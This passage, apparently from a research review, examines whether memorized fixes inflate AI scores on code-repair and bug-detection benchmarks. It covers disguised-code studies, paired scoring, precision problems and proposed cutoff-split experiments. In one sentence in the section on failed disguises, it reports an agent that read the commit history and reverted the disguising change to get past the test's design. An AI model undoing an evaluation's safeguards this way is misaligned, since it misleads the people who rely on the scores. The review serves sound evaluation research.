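People also do worse on disguised code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared language models with 50 computer science students who had predicted the output of short functions in an earlier experiment. The students were right 40.5% of the time on the original code and 38.7% when the names were meaningless. Their accuracy fell to 34.2% when the order of execution was hard to follow, and to 31.1% with both changes.

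The students' scores fell by 9.4 points in total, similar to many of the falls in the repair studies, though the students presumably hadn't memorized the functions. Their task was different, and the changes to the order of execution were harsher than those made by De Koning and colleagues. Meaningless names alone lowered the students' scores by less than two points, which suggests that poor names are a modest obstacle in short functions. Names may matter more in a large project, where a reader has to use them to decide which files to open.

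Agents can struggle with an unfamiliar layout even when most names stay the same. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed SWE-bench Verified projects so that agents had to read more files. It routed imports through chains of extra files, placed misleading copies near the file at fault, and moved constants into separate data files. The programs behaved as before, but the average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. That 17-point fall is larger than any in Chen and colleagues' study, but Li and colleagues designed their changes to add difficulty.

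The most direct evidence comes from Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*. They asked models to predict the output of programs from public benchmarks, then changed the inputs so that the published answers were wrong. A model that still gave a published answer was probably remembering it. They repeated both tests with names that were hard to tell apart, such as long runs of similar characters, and with misleading ones. These are the results for programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems:

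| Model and names | Correct on the original inputs | Old answers given for new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original names | 82.9% | 13 |
| GPT-4o, confusing names | 68.7% | 5 |
| GPT-4o, misleading names | 82.3% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, original names | 80.2% | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, confusing names | 56.4% | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, misleading names | 75.5% | 3 |

The last column supports the basic idea of disguising code, since models recalled fewer old answers when the names changed. But the fall in accuracy doesn't match the loss of recall. Misleading names removed most of GPT-4o's remembered answers but lowered its accuracy by less than one point, while confusing names removed fewer and lowered it by 14 points, probably because the code was harder to read. The counts are small and the task isn't repair, but the results are a strong reason not to treat a fall in success as a direct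 measure of memory.

### Errors and failed disguises

A rewrite can also accidentally change what the code does. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) checked 39 published rewriting rules for C and C++ that were supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, and rejected 23 because they changed it. If a rewrite adds a second bug, a correct repair of the first may still fail the tests, and the failure will look as if the model had relied on remembering the original fix.

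The newer repair studies guard against this. De Koning and colleagues tested their rewriting program and inspected its output, and Chen and colleagues ran each project's own tests. Tests can still miss a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues' translation layer could also introduce errors when it converts commands between the two sets of names, but the unchanged score on the 110 new tasks suggests that such errors were rare.

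A disguise can also fail to hide the project, in which case the drop in score understates the effect of memory. A class renamed `LedgerSuite` still has the same methods, arranged in much the same way, and uses the same outside libraries. In *When Names Disappear*, models sometimes gave remembered answers even after every name had changed. Agents can also remove the disguise. In *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), one agent read the project's commit history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version.

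### Smaller falls with repeated runs

Mahmud and colleagues measured random variation more carefully than the other teams. They tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with two agent frameworks on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. Each rewritten version combined three of 14 kinds of change, such as renamed variables, reversed conditions and code that never runs. The changes affected about 7% of the lines.

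The success rate fell significantly in only six of the 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark, and by no more than 6.7 points. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest fall. As in Chen and colleagues' study, effort rose more consistently than the failure rate. The cost of a successful run on SWE-bench Verified increased in every combination, by 4% to 23%.

Scores fell by an average of about 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.8 on SWE-bench Pro. If memory were the main cause, the fall should have been larger on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI had found more contamination. These results suggest that agents are somewhat sensitive to odd-looking code whether or not they have memorized the fix. They don't rule out a larger memory effect, because an agent could still recognize the project from its file names, which were all unchanged, and from its other names, most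 of which were too.

### How much of the score is memory

The evidence suggests that memory inflates SWE-bench Verified scores by somewhere between one or two points and about 11. The low end comes from Mahmud and colleagues' light rewriting, which probably left much of the models' memory usable. The high end is GPT-5.4 mini's drop under the full disguise, which includes the benefit of knowing the project. GPT-5.1 dropped 8.4 points and DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped 6.0, but neither had a matching test on new tasks, so part of each drop may have occurred because the disguise made the tasks harder.

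Under the full disguise, scores fell by 8% of their original value for DeepSeek and up to 24% for GPT-5.4 mini. Wu and colleagues compared exposed and clean tasks, a method with quite different weaknesses, and found reductions of 5% to 12% for the leading submissions. Given both results, memory is unlikely to account for most of a capable model's score on this benchmark.

On Defects4J, light rewriting lowered the commercial models' scores by four to six points on bugs they could already fix. The drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller, because bugs that a model never fixes can't lower its score further. Weak open models' scores fell much more in relative terms, though selection exaggerates their drops. The larger drops in BloomAPR aren't a usable estimate of memorization, because the study had no new bugs for comparison and the repair systems failed so often after trivial changes.

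None of these experiments included the models that now score 95% or more on SWE-bench Verified. Those models may have memorized more, but they may also be better at working with unfamiliar code, so the older results don't show how far their scores would fall on disguised code.

A better experiment would apply the same disguise to old and new bugs from one project, such as Django, and run several models on both. Each model's familiarity with the project would be the same for both sets, so a larger drop in scores on the old bugs would be much better evidence that the models had memorized the fixes.

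## Whether remembering a fix helps a model find a bug nobody has reported

In the disguised-code experiments on repair, researchers told the model that something was broken, usually by giving it an issue or a failing test. They also gave models the issue text in the tests where models named the faulty file without seeing any code. A code reviewer, or an agent checking a program before release, has no issue or failing test and must first decide whether there is a bug at all. Nearly all the evidence on contamination is therefore about repair and may not apply to detection.

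Memorized fixes could easily help a model less with finding unreported bugs than with repairing known ones. When a model is asked to repair a known bug, it can use the description to recall the matching fix. Without a description, it has to pick out the one line, among thousands of ordinary ones, that differs from the version it memorized.

### How much a bug report gives away

Some bug reports contain the fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 SWE-bench patches that a GPT-4 agent wrote and that passed all the tests. For 82 of them (32.67%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. The share was about the same for SWE-bench Lite (18 of 54) and SWE-bench Verified (37 of 112). In one SymPy task, the issue included the exact code change needed. Grosse's report on the Django username bug similarly included a working pattern.

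The 32.67% figure may overstate what the agent could have copied, because Aleithan and colleagues treat the comments as part of the model's input, while a standard SWE-bench run supplies only the issue. The agent might also have solved some of these tasks without the hint. Still, when a report contains the fix, a model can pass without remembering it or having much skill, and a reviewer looking for unreported bugs has no such report to work from.

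### Finding a bug from the name of a feature

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find bugs without a bug report. It uses 200 real bug fixes from 200 open-source web applications and gives the agent the code from just before each fix. The agent also gets a running copy of the application, a browser, and one sentence naming part of the product, such as board sharing in the project-management tool Focalboard. It doesn't get the issue, the tests or the project's history, and it has no internet access, so it can't look up the fix.

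The Focalboard bug shows why finding an unreported bug is hard. When one user shares a board with another, it should appear in the recipient's sidebar but doesn't. The person who shared it sees nothing wrong, and the recipient can still open the board through a direct link. Seeing the failure takes nine steps and two accounts, although the developers' fix adds only one function call.

After the agent finishes, another agent uses the application in a browser to check that the bug is gone and nearby features still work. The best of the 15 agents, Grok 4.6, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Four others scored between 56.5% and 57.5%, too close to rank with 200 tasks. The weakest scored 28.0%.

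Yao and colleagues then gave five of the agents a description of each bug and of the correct behaviour:

| Agent's model | Told only the product area | Told what the bug was | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.0% | 96.0% | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.0% | 96.0% | 54.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 43.5% | 96.0% | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.0% | 96.5% | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 51.5% | 96.5% | 45.0 |

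The bug descriptions were unusually helpful. The one for Focalboard was an instruction to make sharing a board also add it to the new member's default sidebar category, which is almost a statement of the fix. Ordinary users' reports would probably have raised the scores less. The researchers had also chosen bugs that were hard to find but obvious once seen, which widens the gap between the two columns. Even so, the agents had overlooked about half or more of the bugs, though they could clearly repair nearly all of them.

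To see where the agents went wrong, a model read the record of each run and judged how far the agent had got. These are the averages for 14 agents:

| Stage | Runs that got this far |
|---|---|
| Found the feature containing the bug | 75.4% |
| Recognized the faulty behaviour | 50.0% |
| Found the cause | 43.8% |
| Fixed the bug | 41.0% |
| Fixed it without breaking nearby features | 40.8% |

The largest loss, 25.4 percentage points, came at recognizing the faulty behaviour. But agents failed to reach the right feature in 24.6% of runs, so choosing where to look was about as much of a problem.

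Some agents saw the failure but didn't recognise it as one. Yao and colleagues inspected four runs on the Focalboard task, and in each the agent reached the sidebar where the board was missing. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated this as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra moved on to other problems. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behaviour was intended, because the project's existing tests didn't expect the sidebar to change.

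### What the low scores suggest about memory

The results suggest that remembering a fix doesn't help a model much with detecting the bug. All 200 fixes were public before the test. If memorized fixes made bugs easy to spot, we might expect agents to have found more of them, especially since the name of the product area could prompt a model to recall the fix. Claude Opus 5's failure on Focalboard would also be surprising if it clearly remembered the corrected code.

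Yao and colleagues' results don't establish that remembering a fix helps a model find an unreported bug, because they did not report testing whether the models had memorized the fixes or comparing fixes from before and after each model's training cutoff. The applications in their study are less famous than Django, with a median of about 4,600 GitHub stars, so the models may have memorized little about them. Some of the fixes may also be too recent for some models to have seen.

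A score of 59% could still include many bugs that an agent found because it remembered the corrected code, since nobody knows what the agents would have scored without any memory of these projects. In a side experiment that removed the instruction to test in the browser, GPT-5.6 Luna opened a browser on only two of the 200 tasks, yet it passed 39.5%, compared with 42.0% with the instruction. These bugs were supposed to be hard to see from the code alone, so Luna may have remembered some of the corrections, or it may be good at finding such bugs by reading code and sending requests to the server. GLM 5.3 fell much further without the instruction, from 43.5% to 31.5%.

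### How memory could help or mislead a reviewer

A model that remembers the corrected code can detect an old bug because the buggy code differs from the version it remembers. It can detect a bug planted in a famous project the same way. This would count as detection on a benchmark, but it wouldn't help the model find a bug that nobody has fixed.

Remembering the buggy version could make a bug harder for a model to find. A bug often stays in a project for years before anyone notices it, and every copy of the code from that period contains it. Old releases and other projects' copies may still contain it after the fix. A model trained on many of these copies may fail to flag the faulty line because the line appeared so often in its training data.

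Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, provide some evidence that models do retain buggy versions. They took 546 Defects4J bugs whose fixes change existing lines, gave seven models the code up to the faulty line, and asked them to continue. They then compared the first line each model wrote with the developers' old and corrected versions. These are the results for four of the models:

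| Model | Wrote the corrected line exactly | Wrote the buggy line exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 57 | 42 |

GPT-4o reproduced either the buggy line or the corrected one for more than half of the bugs, and was equally likely to write each. A model may therefore be able to reproduce both versions without being able to identify the correct one.

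In one example, a function compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an object called an iterator to step through the outline of each. The developers had originally used `p1` both times:

```java
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);   // original, with the bug
iterator2 = p2.getPathIterator(null);   // corrected
```

GPT-3.5 wrote the buggy line. It may have memorized the line, but repeating `p1` is also an easy mistake, and a model that had never seen the project could make it for the same reason the developers did. An exact match with an old bug is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than an exact match with a long, unusual passage.

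The paper's summary says 44.44% of the bugs the models wrote were identical to the historical ones, although the counts in its main table come to about 40%. Both percentages depend on a loose definition of a bug, but the table's counts of exact matches don't. Guo and colleagues couldn't run the single lines the models wrote, so they also counted a line as buggy if its text was closer to the old buggy version than to the corrected one.

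The experiment tested code completion, not bug detection. A model that writes a faulty line when asked for the most likely continuation may still notice the fault when asked to review that line. To test whether familiarity makes a model overlook bugs, researchers would have to ask it to review code it had memorized in buggy form, then compare how often it finds those bugs with how often it finds similar ones in unfamiliar code.

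### Scoring the buggy and fixed versions together

Before anyone can measure the effect of memory on detection, they need a score that separates detection from suspicion. As with planted bugs, researchers can show the model the buggy and fixed versions separately, and give credit only if it flags the first and clears the second:

paired score = pairs with both versions judged correctly ÷ all pairs

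Suppose a test contains 100 such pairs, and three reviewers go through them:

| Reviewer | Buggy versions flagged | Fixed versions cleared | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | About 50 | About 50 | About 25% |
| Reads the code with some skill | 60 | 90 | 50–60% |

On the buggy versions alone, the reviewer who flags everything scores 100% and the skilled one scores 60%. The paired score ranks the skilled reviewer higher. Its exact score depends on how many of its ten false alarms involve bugs it caught in the buggy versions.

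Some models behave much like the reviewer who flags everything. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) tested small and older models on security vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples, so it would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only vulnerable code, but it cleared only 4.5% of the patched samples. GPT-4.1 mini did the reverse, flagging 5.7% and clearing 93.6%. A model's paired score can't be higher than the lower of its two rates, so neither model could have judged more than about 6% of the pairs correctly.

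The F1 score doesn't solve this problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), about half of the functions were vulnerable, so a dummy program that flagged every function had an F1 of 0.67. The best language model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for the task, had an F1 of 0.71. The gap in accuracy was much larger, with 50.3% for the dummy program and 72.0% for the model.

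It is hard to tell that fixed code no longer has the bug because it looks so much like the buggy version. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that models trained to detect vulnerabilities often flagged the patched code too, because it had the same general pattern as the vulnerable code.

*Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on vulnerabilities and found that 30.3% of their correct verdicts relied on faulty reasoning. Fewer than 30% of responses reasoned correctly about both versions of the same code. A strict paired test should therefore require the model to name the specific fault in the buggy version and not report it in the fixed one. This also avoids penalising a model for finding a different, real bug present in both versions.

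Paired scoring doesn't remove the effect of memory. A model that has memorized the fix can tell the two versions apart by recognising the corrected one, and would get full marks without understanding the bug.

### Why one known bug can't measure precision

Benchmarks built from real fixes usually list one bug per task. That is enough to measure recall but not precision, because the program will contain other, unlisted bugs.

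Suppose an agent reports ten faults in a program. One is the bug listed in the benchmark, four are real bugs that nobody has recorded, and five are false alarms. Its true precision is 50%, but a grader that accepts only the listed bug will calculate 10%. SWEeper-Bench avoids this error by not scoring precision. An agent gets no credit for fixing other real bugs, and no penalty for unnecessary changes unless they break one of the features that the grading agent checks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark therefore measures recall.

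An incomplete answer key gives a further advantage to models that remember the fixes. The key lists only the bugs that developers happened to find and fix in public. A model that remembers the project's history will tend to report those bugs, while an equally good model without that memory may report others that are just as real. When both are scored against this key, the first model will seem to have better recall and precision.

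To estimate precision properly, people have to check at least a random sample of each model's reports that match nothing in the answer key. Reviewers should not know which model wrote each report, and for bugs that appear only when the program runs, they should try to reproduce the failure.

### What code-review benchmarks do about contamination

Code review benchmarks come closer to testing bug detection than SWE-bench does, because the model has to decide what is wrong with a proposed change. Many use old pull requests from public projects, and their builders differ in how seriously they treat contamination.

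*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 pull requests from the same 12 Python projects as SWE-bench. Human reviewers asked for significant changes to 500 of them, and the other 500 needed none. The model sees each pull request as it was before the first human review. The later discussion and the corrected code are public, and Wu and colleagues found that every commercial model they tested had trained on all 12 projects. But the *SWR-Bench* paper doesn't mention contamination among its threats to validity.

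The models did poorly on it anyway. With the best review tool in the study, GPT-5 found 35.9% of the listed problems, and only 14.7% of its comments matched one. It found 65.0% of the problems that affected how the program behaved. The rest were mainly suggestions about code structure, on which competent reviewers can disagree.

When Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times, it found only 27 of the roughly 950 listed problems every time. If it had firmly memorized the human reviewers' comments, it should have found the same problems more consistently. Weaker memories could still have affected some runs and not others.

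The low precision may partly reflect the incomplete answer key, since the grader counts any comment that doesn't match it as a false alarm. Zeng and colleagues reduced this risk by removing pull requests whose code seemed to have needed a later fix. They also read 100 of the supposed false alarms and sorted them by cause, most often a failure to understand the surrounding code. In one, the tool warned that a variable might have the wrong type, although the same commit had explicitly set its type. They had no category for real bugs missing from the answer key, but they were looking for reasons the tool was wrong rather than checking whether it was.

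Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, used newly generated mistakes. They took 2,500 public pull requests in five languages and, for most of them, had a language model write its own version of the change from a description of the change's purpose. A model then compared that version with the developers' final code and turned the differences into a checklist of problems for a reviewer to find. The flawed code is new, so no model can have memorized it, but the developers' version is public and serves as the answer key. As with bugs planted in famous projects, a model that remembers the original can look for differences. Some of those differences, such as the choice of names, aren't bugs.

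Sphinx includes 50 correct changes for every 450 flawed ones. The model should make no comment on the correct ones, but they contribute only 10% of the score, so a model that never approved anything would lose at most ten points.

Of these benchmarks, *SWE-PRBench* (2026) takes the most care to guard against memorization. It uses only pull requests from a six-month period, avoids the most popular projects, favours projects with copyleft licences, and excludes anything too similar to known benchmarks. The paper also argues that a memorized patch can't solve its hardest problems, which require tracing how one file depends on another. That may be too optimistic, because a model that remembers the corrected file could identify the missing code without tracing the dependency. The paper accepts that some risk remains and recommends testing each model only on pull requests merged after that model's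 training cutoff.

Memorized fixes were less of a problem in McAleese and colleagues' study of code critics, because its naturally occurring bugs came from answers ChatGPT had recently written, and no developer had published fixes for them.

### Detection before and after a training cutoff

Zibaeirad and Vieira directly compared detection on old and new bugs. They collected 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and prepared a vulnerable and a patched code sample for each. Of the 834 samples, 628 date from 2024 or earlier and 206 from 2025. Eight models judged whether each sample was vulnerable, with and without a hint about the kind of flaw to look for.

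The models' average accuracy was 44.3% on the older samples and 44.7% on those from 2025. Guessing would give 50%, but the researchers counted refusals as errors, and one model refused most of the time. They conclude that contamination gave no measurable advantage.

That conclusion is too strong, because the best model averaged only 52.1%, close to chance, which leaves almost no success that memory could explain. If a model can't tell vulnerable code from patched code even when it may have seen the patch, its score can't drop much on new code. The result does show that possible exposure to the fixes wasn't enough to make these models useful detectors, but a stronger model might make better use of what it remembers.

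The models' training cutoffs also make the comparison harder to interpret. CodeLlama's training ended around September 2022, so many of the "old" vulnerabilities were new to it too. The two models with the latest cutoffs, both from the Qwen family, were among the three whose accuracy fell on the 2025 samples. Memorization would produce that pattern, but the drops were only 0.8 and 4.8 points, within the margin of error of about seven points for 206 samples.

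Zibaeirad and Vieira also gave some models extra training on public collections of vulnerabilities. These models did no better on vulnerabilities that appeared in the collections than on others. But the researchers had matched vulnerabilities by their official identifiers, and the collections often contained a different function or a wrong label for the same identifier. They estimate that about 84% of the overlapping samples carried no useful information to memorize. The result is therefore better evidence about the quality of the collections than about what happens when a model has seen the fix.

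Near-chance scores can reflect the limits of the test as well as those of the model. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested 13 models on 400 pairs and found that earlier work had underestimated models by showing them functions without the surrounding code. Zibaeirad and Vieira included related functions and definitions, but the models they tested couldn't search the whole kernel or run anything, both of which current agents can do.

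*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) infers too much from a single failure. No model found a vulnerability in the plugin Responsive Lightbox that had become public on September 15, 2025, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models hadn't learned the answers from their training data. But they also assumed that the models' training had ended in the first half of 2025, in which case the training data couldn't have included this vulnerability. A model could also have seen a report of a vulnerability and still failed to recognise it in the code.

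The best evidence that knowing a project could help a model find bugs comes from repair. *CVE-Factory* (2026) had agents fix known vulnerabilities and found that they did worse on those published after a model's release. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to unfamiliarity with the projects rather than to memorized patches. One model, Qwen3-Coder, took an average of 6.4 steps to make its first successful edit on the older vulnerabilities and 10.3 on the newer ones. An agent looking for unreported bugs also has to find its way around the code, so knowing the project should help there too. In SWEeper-Bench, about a quarter of runs ended without the agent reaching the right feature.

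### An experiment that would separate the effects

A better test would use current agents and bugs from projects that the models know well. The agents would get the code and be able to run it, but would have no issue report, failing test, project history or internet access. Each agent would examine a buggy and a fixed version of the code, and would have to identify the fault in the buggy version without also reporting it in the fixed one.

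A time split for repair can ignore when developers wrote the faulty code. For detection that date matters, since a model may have learned to accept the buggy version as normal. The test would therefore need three groups of bugs:

| Bug introduced | Bug fixed | What the model may have seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Before the cutoff | Both versions |
| Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Only the buggy version |
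| After the cutoff | After the cutoff | Neither version |

Comparing the first two rows would give the effect of having seen the fix:

effect of the fix = detection rate with both versions seen − detection rate with only the buggy version seen

Comparing the last two would show whether seeing the buggy version makes the bug harder to find:

effect of the buggy version = detection rate with only the buggy version seen − detection rate with neither seen

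A negative result from the second formula would mean that familiarity had misled the model.

The groups could also differ in difficulty. Bugs that go unnoticed for years are probably harder to find than bugs that developers fix within a week, and the middle row would contain many of these long-lived bugs. Researchers could match the groups by how long each bug survived. They could also test a similar model with an earlier cutoff on the same bugs, as in the comparison of two DeepSeek releases on fresh repair tasks. New code can reuse older code, as Wu and colleagues point out, so the dates would reduce the models' exposure without eliminating it.

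Running every task a second time with the bug report would show whether memory helps more with repair than with detection. The experiment would need many bugs, because even with 200 in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two detection rates is about ten percentage points.

A rougher version is possible without new runs. Every fix in SWEeper-Bench has a merge date, and the 15 agents use models with different training cutoffs, so researchers could split each model's existing results into fixes merged before and after its cutoff. If the 200 tasks split evenly for some model, a difference of about 14 points between the halves would be enough to stand out from chance.
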